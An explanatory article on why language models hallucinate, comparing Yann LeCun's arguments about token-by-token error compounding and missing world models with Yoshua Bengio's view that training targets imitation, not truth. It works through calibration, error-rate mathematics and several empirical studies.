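# Why language models hallucinate: the architectural diagnosis and the missing-belief diagnosis

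## What hallucination, next-token prediction and calibration mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked these three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot replied that it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from. Researchers call this kind of output a hallucination.

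Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who both received the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, explain hallucination differently. LeCun, a professor at New York University and executive chairman of the start-up AI Labs, blames the design. A language model writes one small piece of text after another, and in his view each piece is another chance to go wrong. He also thinks it lacks a world model, an internal model of how the world changes that a system could use to predict consequences and plan. PPC Land reported that he told a New York University seminar that language models "cannot be made factual". Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, blames the training target, because models learn to imitate what people write and then to please the people who rate them, but never to report how probable a claim is.

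In practice, LeCun and Bengio disagree about how much has to be replaced. LeCun wants a different kind of system, one that learns from video, audio and scientific data as well as text, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that his remedy "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed", and that existing networks and training tools would carry over. LeCun is mainly concerned with planning and the physical world and Bengio with safety, and both see hallucination as one symptom among several.

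### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the PGGB paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 each time; the right answer is 1. The model receives tokens rather than individual letters, which makes letters hard to count.

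Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is feasible, as LeCun points out in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, because the number of possible words is finite. A sampling step then picks one token according to those probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This loop is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

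p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* draws out a consequence: the same function runs at every step, and any plan or concept has to arise again inside its computation, since only the tokens carry over.

Sampling can involve chance. With "greedy" sampling, the program always takes the likeliest token. The temperature setting controls how often it takes less likely ones, and a second setting can restrict the choice to the likeliest few. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries, though the differences may be superficial. When Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) varied these settings in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Llama models gave identical responses only 34% of the time, but the researchers'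 classification of the responses agreed 85% of the time.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts it to predict each next token. The aim is to minimise the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gave to a text x that occurred. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6. The model therefore does well when the probabilities it gives to continuations roughly match how often they occur. In post-training, developers show the model expert answers, have people rate its outputs, or automatically check outputs that are programs or mathematical proofs, and then adjust the model to make the better outputs more likely. Most chatbots that the public uses have been through both stages, so a claim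 about a pretrained model may not hold for the finished product.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. Gibberish is not a hallucination because it is not plausible and misleads nobody. A false guess that the model marks as a guess is an error but not a hallucination, because the reader has a reason to check it. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know", is abstention, which may be unhelpful but is not false.

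The definition depends only on the output, not on what caused the falsehood. If the training text contained a wrong date and the model reproduces it, the user sees the same confident falsehood as if the model had made the date up. Some researchers exclude this case because they define hallucination as output without any grounding in the training data. HALoGEN, a benchmark described in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by whether the wrong fact was present during pretraining. This distinction is useful even under the broader definition, because correcting the training text would remove a copied falsehood but might not remove an invented one. Kalai and colleagues argue in both versions of their paper that models would still invent falsehoods after pretraining on error-free text.

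An answer can also contradict a document the user supplied, which the literature calls an intrinsic hallucination. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model's summary states that the company exceeded them. Researchers who study summaries judge them against the document, so they would mark down a summary that contradicted a mistaken article even if the summary were correct about the world.

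Hallucination differs from lying in that it requires no intention to deceive. For this reason, some writers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false memories that some patients produce without trying to mislead anyone. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) takes up that proposal, along with the objection that "hallucination" implies perception, which language models lack. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews philosophical critics who go further and describe the models as indifferent to truth. "Hallucination" is still the usual term.

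Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use a test to divide hallucinations into two kinds. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, adding no hints. If any version brings out the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question: people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. If every version brings out a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation", in a narrower sense than the clinical one. The researchers acknowledge that this second label is provisional, because another rephrasing might bring out the right answer. The test is useful because it separates facts that the model cannot produce at all from facts that it produces only when the question is put the right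 way.

### Why studies disagree about the word

The term "hallucination" has several meanings partly because its use has changed over time. In machine translation research, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any statement the source document didn't support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) codified this usage, defining hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Because chatbots often answer without a source document, the word increasingly came to mean statements that are false about the world.

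Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the assumptions each study makes about what counts as true, what information the model could see, and what prevails when sources conflict. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries may count this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge will count it as correct.

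Studies also differ on whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues examined papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, all but one held that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. A claim that a method cuts hallucinations by 40% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted, which could be unsupported sentences in summaries, wrong answers about the world, or a total that includes cautious answers and abstentions.

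### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen. The standard illustration, which goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. If she announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about thirty of them, her 30% forecasts are calibrated. She is a calibrated forecaster if the same is true of her forecasts at every other probability. A calibrated forecaster may still know little about whether it will rain on a given day. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

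Calibration has two meanings for language models. A model is calibrated to the text if it gives each kind of text the probability that kind has in the training distribution. It is calibrated about claims if its probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% probability are true. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by the event that is given a probability, which is "this token comes next" in the first and "this assertion is true" in the second.

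Suppose that nine out of ten texts that begin a certain sentence finish it with a popular falsehood. A model calibrated to the text would give the false ending a probability of about 90%. A model calibrated about claims could also give a false claim 90%, but only about one in ten of all the claims it rated at 90% would be false. Bengio wants the second kind of probability, specifically the posterior, which is the probability of a claim after updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he separates "someone wrote X", which he calls a communication act, from "X is true".

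Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration to the text, and Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a model with this property must hallucinate at a certain rate on some kinds of fact. Researchers can measure calibration about claims by asking a model how confident it is in each of its answers, but this doesn't show how often the model is wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

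### Four test cases

The two diagnoses are easier to compare on particular failures than on hallucination in general. Four cases will serve.

The first is the birthday of an obscure person. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn. The question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, no rule connects a name to a date, and a private person's birthday may appear in a single document or in none.

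In a long biography, one early error can lead to others. A model asked for a page on the life of a minor nineteenth-century engineer might open accurately, then put her birth in the wrong city in the third sentence. The rest of the page gives her a school in that city, a local patron and a bridge over its river, all fictitious and all consistent with the first mistake. Kim and colleagues use the word "snowball" for this kind of elaboration. FActScore breaks a long text into single facts and checks each against a reference source, which makes it possible to count the errors and see where they begin.

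In the third case, the falsehood is a misconception that many people repeat. Bengio's example is the claim that the Earth is flat, though most of what people write about the Earth's shape is correct. A harder example is the belief that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, which sounds scientific and which people repeat in good faith. The model's training data contains the false claim many times, along with corrections. The TruthfulQA benchmark tests whether models repeat such falsehoods.

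The last case is a question about a physical situation that text rarely describes. A ruler lies with half its length over the edge of a table, with an apple on the end above the table and a coin on the end above the floor. What happens to the coin if somebody picks up the apple? The ruler tips and the coin falls, which anyone can check by trying it. Textbooks explain levers, but few documents describe this arrangement or its outcome.

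## The argument that errors compound token by token

LeCun's best-known argument that language models cannot stop hallucinating is a short calculation about autoregressive generation. He presented it in March 2023 at a debate organised by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, and then summarised it in a Twitter thread. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces the thread. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) similarly describes hallucination as a drift, during generation, into fluent but unsupported text.

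### The calculation

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, drew a large tree containing every possible sequence of tokens and, inside it, a smaller tree containing the correct answers. Writing an answer means following one path through the branches, a token at a time, and a wrong token takes the path out of the smaller tree. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

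1. Each new token has a probability e of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers.
2. Errors are independent, so e is the same whatever the model has written so far.
3. The model cannot undo an error, so an answer that has left the set never returns to it.
4. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

In his thread, LeCun gives only the probability e and the conclusion. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford website, Miranda (2026) supplies the assumptions that connect them and adds that e must be the same at every position.

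If the error rate per token, e, is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37. At 500 tokens the probability is below 0.01. Miranda expresses the decay as a half-life, the length at which the chance of a fully correct answer falls to one half. It is roughly 0.69 divided by e, so about 70 tokens when e is 0.01 and about 700 when e is 0.001. Halving e only doubles the half-life. For a 1,000-token answer to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, e would have to be about one in 9,500.

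In a follow-up to the thread, LeCun wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that uses people's ratings, may reduce e but leaves the model "subject to exponential divergence". He thought the only full solution was a fluent model that does not generate text autoregressively. However, according to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), he allowed that a planner on top of the language model, or a chain of thought (intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer), could solve the problem.

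His Harvard slides of March 2024 repeated the formula without mentioning independence and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview that month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called independence "a very strong assumption" but still described the drift as exponential. Fridman asked whether a model might be drawn toward the truth, since the training text presumably contains more truth than error. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are so varied that no training set covers them, and the model will answer those with nonsense. Unlike the calculation, this argument does not depend on the length of the answer, since a model could fail on an unfamiliar question with its first word.

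By 2025 his slides included the assumption. *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, by MCnad, reports that he stated the claim at the AI Action Summit "assuming independence of errors", and PPC Land found the same words in his slides for the New York University seminar of September 2025. The conclusion on those slides was unchanged.

### Whether the chance of error stays the same

The calculation can do without independence as far as the first error is concerned. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token is wrong, e₂ the chance that the second is wrong given that the first was right, and so on. The probability that the whole answer is free of error is then exactly

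(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

for any system that produces text in steps. This product falls to zero only if the chances of error add up without limit. They do if every one of them is 0.01. If the chance of error instead shrinks as correct text accumulates, say to 0.01 divided by the position of the token, the sum grows extremely slowly, and the probability of a faultless answer is still about 0.93 after 500 tokens and 0.87 after a million. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on e staying above some fixed level however long the answer gets.

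If one error makes others more likely to follow, errors cluster in fewer answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 tokens each and makes 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 answers contain none. If they come in runs of ten consecutive tokens, each within a single answer, there are only ten runs, so at least 90 answers contain no error. For the same number of errors, clustering leaves more answers free of them, but the flawed answers, like the drifting biography, are much worse.

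Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of a uniform error rate. They divide tokens into a few "key" ones, which carry factual claims, logical steps or changes of topic, and a majority that grammar and the preceding text largely determine. If an answer has k key tokens, they write its chance of being correct as approximately

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

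where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others, which they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. What follows depends on how fast k grows. If k grows with the logarithm of the length, the chance of a correct answer falls as a power of the length, far more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. If k stops growing, because even a long argument rests on a limited number of decisions, the chance eventually stays level.

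If a fixed share of tokens is key, k grows in proportion to n, and dividing tokens into two kinds still gives exponential decay, only with a longer half-life. Arbuzov and colleagues rely most on another group's finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, which is a fixed share. At 9%, with an error rate of 0.02 on key tokens and none elsewhere, the half-life would be about 380 tokens. The claim that k grows more slowly than the text is a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues draw on other people's results and measure nothing themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Dependence on distant context is also an imperfect sign that a token matters, since the date in a one-line answer about a birthday matters but depends on no distant context.

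The chance of an error can also vary with wording that ought not to matter, and a single value of e averages over that variation. In the 2023 forum exchange *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant asked a small version of ChatGPT where the white rook stood on a chessboard. It answered wrongly nine times out of ten when the description of the row began with "3 empty squares" and listed their coordinates, but only four times out of ten when the description said "three" and left the coordinates out.

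### Whether the model can undo an error

The premise that errors are permanent does more work than any other. Miranda proposes replacing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an answer that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, departures and returns balance, and the share of steps spent on track settles at

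r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91. The answer goes off track on average once in every 100 tokens on track and takes about ten tokens to get back. The share on track approaches 0.91 within a few dozen tokens and stays there however long the text is. With r = 0, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. If recovery is rare, with r = 0.001, the share settles at about 0.09.

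Recovery does not erase errors the model has already written. With e = 0.01, the chance that a 500-token text contains no error anywhere is still below 0.01, whatever the value of r. This hardly matters for a mathematical problem, because the reader needs only the final answer, and a model that corrects its slip has succeeded. The same recovery rate can be poor for a biography, where the reader relies on every sentence.

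The strongest objection in the forum exchange concerned texts of the first kind. One commenter, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong intermediate answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which LeCun's formula does not allow. Another commenter replied that this refutes only the claim that factual errors accumulate steadily. That commenter thought a second claim was much stronger, that a model moves ever further from the kind of text it was trained on.

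This second claim draws on research on behaviour cloning, in which a system learns a task only by copying recordings of an expert. Experts seldom get into trouble, so the recordings seldom show how to get out of it, and a small mistake takes the learner into situations for which it has no example. A commenter called Razied applied this to language models, using the example of a chatbot playing chess. If the chatbot wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it continues as though it had been, and its moves become nonsensical. He wrote that training on a vast collection of such mistakes and their corrections would help, but that the collection would have to be many times larger than the internet. When he repeated the test with GPT-4, the model played legal and decent moves until about thirty moves into the game, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves.

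The cloning argument applies more directly to a pretrained model than to a finished chatbot, which practices continuing its own text during post-training. Ordinary writing also contains corrections. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a small Llama 3 model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook instead. On other attempts it accepted the false premise and went on to describe Zuckerberg as the head of some other technology company. It corrected itself more often when the prompt introduced the opening as a factual statement. This informal test of one sentence shows that r can be greater than zero, but it provides little evidence about the size of r.

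Recovery becomes far more reliable when something outside the model checks the steps. Miranda's example is Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs whose checker accepts or rejects each step, so a system can discard a rejected step and generate another. If a checker catches 90% of wrong steps, the error rate per surviving step drops from 0.01 to about 0.001, and the half-life grows from 70 steps to 700. LeCun's argument still applies, with a smaller e. But if the checker catches every wrong step, errors no longer compound, although the system may still fail to find a valid step. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker. He proposes fitting both formulas to measured success rates at different lengths but has not yet reported any data.

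Voting among several answers is a weaker form of checking. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment where sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common final answer raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works there because correct chains reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different wrong answers. It fails when the model lacks the fact, as in the birthday case, where none of the answers was the correct date.

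The dispute over recovery also depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If an answer leaves the set only when no possible continuation could correct it, errors are permanent by definition, but e is tiny because a model can retract almost any false sentence in the next one. If an answer leaves the set as soon as it contains a false statement, e is large enough to measure, but the model can still reach the right conclusion. LeCun's calculation requires errors to be permanent, as they are under the first definition, and to occur at the rate given by the second.

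### Many wordings of one right answer

Some critics object that the calculation counts every wording but one as a mistake. LeCun's tree avoids this problem because its set of correct answers can include every way of saying the same thing. The objection is relevant to a more mathematical version of the argument from the forum exchange.

In that version, p is the distribution of human text and q the distribution of the text that a model produces. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−n H(p)) under p, where H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the next token is on average. A typical text from the model has a probability under p of about

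exp(−n [D(q‖p) + H(q)])

where D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q differs from p. If the quantity in square brackets exceeds H(p) by some amount τ, the model's text becomes less likely than human text by a factor of exp(−nτ), which shrinks exponentially with length. The commenter who derived this argued that τ is always positive for a real model. That holds for some ways of sampling and not for others: a program that always takes the likeliest token can produce text that is more probable under p than typical human writing.

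Even where τ is positive, the result has little to do with truth. The forum post's author answered that almost any two distributions over long texts diverge exponentially, and that what matters is whether each step makes sense. Two careful biographers who phrase things differently would also diverge exponentially, though both biographies could be accurate throughout. The measure cannot distinguish between writing "came from" instead of "was born in" and giving the wrong city.

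### Tasks that take hours

If models had a fixed error rate of even one in a thousand tokens, they could not finish long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tasks can measure reliably. If a task of that kind took 100,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 50% success rate would imply about seven fatal errors per million tokens.

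These results are strong evidence against an error rate that is both permanent and large. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's milder claim that training lowers e without eliminating it, since success still falls as tasks get longer and a time horizon is itself a half-life. They also provide little information about hallucination, because METR records whether the model completed the task, and a model can do that despite writing false statements along the way. Programming tools also return error messages and test results, which make recovery more likely, while a model writing a biography from memory gets no such signals.

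### How errors build up within an answer

Measuring compounding in factual text requires checking an answer claim by claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026), a single-author preprint, does this for three families of openly available models, Qwen3, OLMo and Llama. The models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a network's size. All of them answered directly, without first writing out a chain of reasoning, so the study does not test the kind of self-correction that Gwern had in mind.

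The prompts came from three benchmarks. FActScore supplied requests for biographies, LongFact++ supplied open-ended questions on 401 topics, and WildHallucinations supplied names of people and things that users had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. Claude divided each answer into single claims. It checked claims from the first two benchmarks by searching the web, and claims from WildHallucinations against a fixed collection of web pages. A claim for which Claude found no support counted as a fabrication, so the count may include some true claims. Chakrabarti did not have people check a sample of these judgements, but he reports that they agreed moderately well with a separate signal computed from the models' probabilities.

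He fitted a curve to the share of unsupported claims from the beginning of an answer to its end. In every family, larger models began with fewer unsupported claims. In most cases they also had a larger "degradation", his term for the rise from start to end divided by the level at the start. This is a relative rise, and it can be large merely because the start is low. For Qwen3 on LongFact++, it works out as follows:

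| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Degradation (relative rise) | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

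The last two columns are calculated from the others and are approximate, because Chakrabarti estimated the starting level and the relative rise with different statistical fits. They qualify his title, because the largest model makes fewer errors than the smallest at every point in the answer. The largest goes from about 11% unsupported to 28%, and the smallest from about 63% to 72%. In percentage points, the rise is greatest for the model with 4 billion parameters and somewhat smaller for the three above it. The headline claim that degradation grows up to 39-fold with size is also based on relative rises. The rise was 5.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which got about nine in ten biographical claims wrong from the start and had little room to get worse, and 229.6% in the 32-billion-parameter model, which started at 13.8%.

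The trend also has exceptions. On biographies, degradation in the OLMo family fell from about 63% to 25% as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters, though the 25% estimate is so uncertain that the true value may be zero.

Even a model that never built on its own mistakes would do worse towards the end of a biography, because biographies usually open with the best-known facts, such as a person's profession and nationality, and move on to details that fewer documents mention. A rise in errors from start to end is therefore not enough to show that early errors cause later ones. To get closer to the cause, Chakrabarti compared neighbouring claims. He calculated how often a claim was unsupported when the one before it was unsupported, and divided this by how often it was unsupported when the one before it was supported. The result is the relative risk of a second fabrication, and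 a value of 1 would mean that the risk is the same in both cases.

In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the relative risk rose with the size of the Qwen3 model, from 1.08 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.40, 1.54 and 1.71 at 8 billion. In the largest model, 50% of claims were unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported, and 29% when it was supported. In the smallest, the figures were 80% and 74%. The ratio rises partly because the rate after a supported claim falls so far, while the difference between the two rates is 20 or 21 percentage points in each of the three larger models. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on a smaller set of prompts, always selecting the most likely token. The relative risk stayed above 1 at every size but no longer rose smoothly, so random sampling is not what links neighbouring errors.

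Restricting the comparison to mixed answers removes topics about which a model knows nothing or everything, but a smaller version of the same difficulty remains. Neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a subject, so a model with no information about the engineer's school years may make three mistakes in a row about them without one causing the next.

Chakrabarti's experiment addresses this by changing the generation process and observing what happens to later claims. While the model under test writes, a larger model runs alongside as an "oracle" (32 billion parameters for the Qwen3 and OLMo models, 8 billion for the Llama ones). For each candidate token x, the procedure computes

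δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the smaller model's probability and p_O the oracle's. The average of δ, weighted by p_M, measures how far the two models disagree overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls decoding risk, measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the candidates. Where the oracle strongly favours a token that the smaller model underrates, the procedure adjusts the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens. It reduces the variance, to half in the most successful settings, and keeps the average disagreement the same. The smaller model then chooses a token from the adjusted probabilities and continues, and Claude checks the remaining claims.

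With this adjustment, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in the six models he tested. It fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 60.6% to 39.4% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The answers stayed about as long and contained almost as many claims, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Increasing the variance did not produce a similar improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models. In a second version, he intervened only on the words between one fabrication and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. This is the study's most direct evidence that the text following an error contributes to later errors, since the intervention changes neither the question nor the earlier false claim.

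The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Chakrabarti tried several timings and strengths and reports the best result for each model, which tends to overstate the gain, and the Qwen3 and OLMo results rest on only about twenty answers per model. The method also needs a stronger model, the oracle, to find where the weaker one goes wrong, and anyone with access to the oracle could ask it to write the answer instead. Holding the average disagreement constant limits how much of the oracle's knowledge enters the answer, but the adjustment still depends on the oracle's probabilities. Chakrabarti treats the figures as an upper bound on what a practical method could achieve.

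He also reports that standard methods for detecting hallucinations from a model's own uncertainty respond less to later fabrications in a chain than to the first. Zhang and colleagues had named this behaviour "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024). In Chakrabarti's account of their work, a model makes a false claim early and then produces fluent text supporting it, although it could identify the claim as false if given the claim on its own.

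### A biography and a birthday

Compounding best fits the biography of the nineteenth-century engineer. Once the model has put her birth in the wrong city, it predicts every later token from text that includes that city, so a local school and a local patron become likely continuations. To recover, the model would have to write something like "in fact, she was born elsewhere", which few biographies contain, so r is probably small. Chakrabarti's pairs of claims show the same pattern on average. Compounding does not explain why the model chose the wrong city. Even the largest Qwen3 model began its LongFact++ answers with about one claim in nine unsupported, before any earlier mistake could have affected them.

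Errors have little room to compound in the birthday answer, because a day and a month take only a few tokens. With e = 0.01, the formula gives a five-token answer a 95% chance of being correct, yet DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on all three attempts. An error rate high enough to produce that result would have to apply to the date itself, and it would reflect what the model had or had not learned about the person. Accordingly, Kalai and colleagues explain such errors without relying on any property of next-word prediction, and they apply their explanation to models that reason or search as well. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the wrong answers were also short, at one digit each.

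## The argument that language models lack a world model, and the designs proposed instead

LeCun's other argument does not depend on the length of an answer, so it could apply to short ones too. If a sampler always drew tokens in exactly the proportions in which they follow one another in human writing, and it were asked what happens to the coin when somebody picks up the apple, it would still produce whatever people tend to write after such questions. No step in the procedure works out what the ruler does or compares one complete answer with another. In LeCun's view, such a system will state falsehoods wherever past wording is a poor guide to the facts.

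He set out this position in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Dawid and LeCun turned that paper into lecture notes in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023). LeCun still held this view in September 2026, when he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models are very limited and cannot lead to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

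### LeCun's premises

LeCun thinks that text carries too little information about the world. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) supports this by comparing a language model's training data with what a young child sees. A typical large model learns from about 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has also received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, through two million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte a second.

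The calculation compares amounts of data, and much of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. LeCun replies that a system cannot learn by prediction from data without such repetition. Dawid and LeCun also argue, without counting bytes, that written sources are unlikely to describe every experiment that people and animals can carry out in the physical world. The ruler with the apple and the coin is one such experiment. Text is the richer source for facts such as a stranger's date of birth, which four years of looking around would not reveal.

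LeCun's next premise is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. It runs its input through the same number of layers to produce a comma as to produce the digit that decides the answer, whereas a person can think for longer about a harder question. A model can approximate this by writing a chain of thought, which LeCun described to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, as a "very, very inefficient" way to get something like reasoning. (The article calls AMI Labs a portfolio company of Zetta, so it is not a disinterested source.) LeCun concedes a good deal here, because a model that writes ten thousand tokens before it answers has done far more computation than one that answers at once, even though the amount per token is fixed. That leaves his claim about efficiency and his view that people reason in abstract representations, not in words.

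LeCun also holds that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. In LeCun and Manyika, he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. The premise about actions matters most for programs that act. At Brown University, he said that almost no current AI agent can predict the outcome of its actions, and that this might make agents dangerous. The premise matters for hallucination when a question asks for the result of an action, as the question about the ruler does.

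The remaining premise is that language models do not plan, because planning requires a search among possible courses of action and they emit one token after another. LeCun makes an exception for systems that generate many candidate answers and use another network to rate them. He calls this a primitive form of search and says that such systems are no longer pure language models, so the premise has little bearing on chatbots that work in this way. LeCun does not claim to have solved planning himself. He told the ETH audience that nobody has shown how to make a machine learn to plan on several levels, as a person going from New York to Paris does by planning first to reach the airport, then to find a taxi, then to walk to the lift.

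LeCun also makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where, he told Gamble, manipulating symbols is itself the reasoning. He regards language models as useful stores of declarative knowledge, or facts that can be stated. An obscure birthday is such a fact, so a model that invents one fails at what LeCun thinks it does best. None of his four premises explains this failure, though they explain the ruler example much better.

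### Evidence on world models inside language models

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's account in a debate reported by The Decoder. He pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. He also cited analyses of the networks' internals suggesting that they develop mathematical pathways nobody programmed. LeCun can accept both points, since he already makes an exception for mathematics. A better test would use text that describes a definite world, which researchers could compare with the network's internals.

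Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from the game Othello. The network received no picture of the board and no rules, yet it learned to predict legal moves with very few errors. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a given square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when they were trained on an untrained network.

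A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity until the probes' output matched a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. So the network had something that meets LeCun's definition, a state together with a rule for how each move changes it, and it had learned this from sequences of symbols alone. Othello is an easy case, however, because the board has 64 squares and the list of moves determines the position completely, while a paragraph leaves much of a physical scene unspecified.

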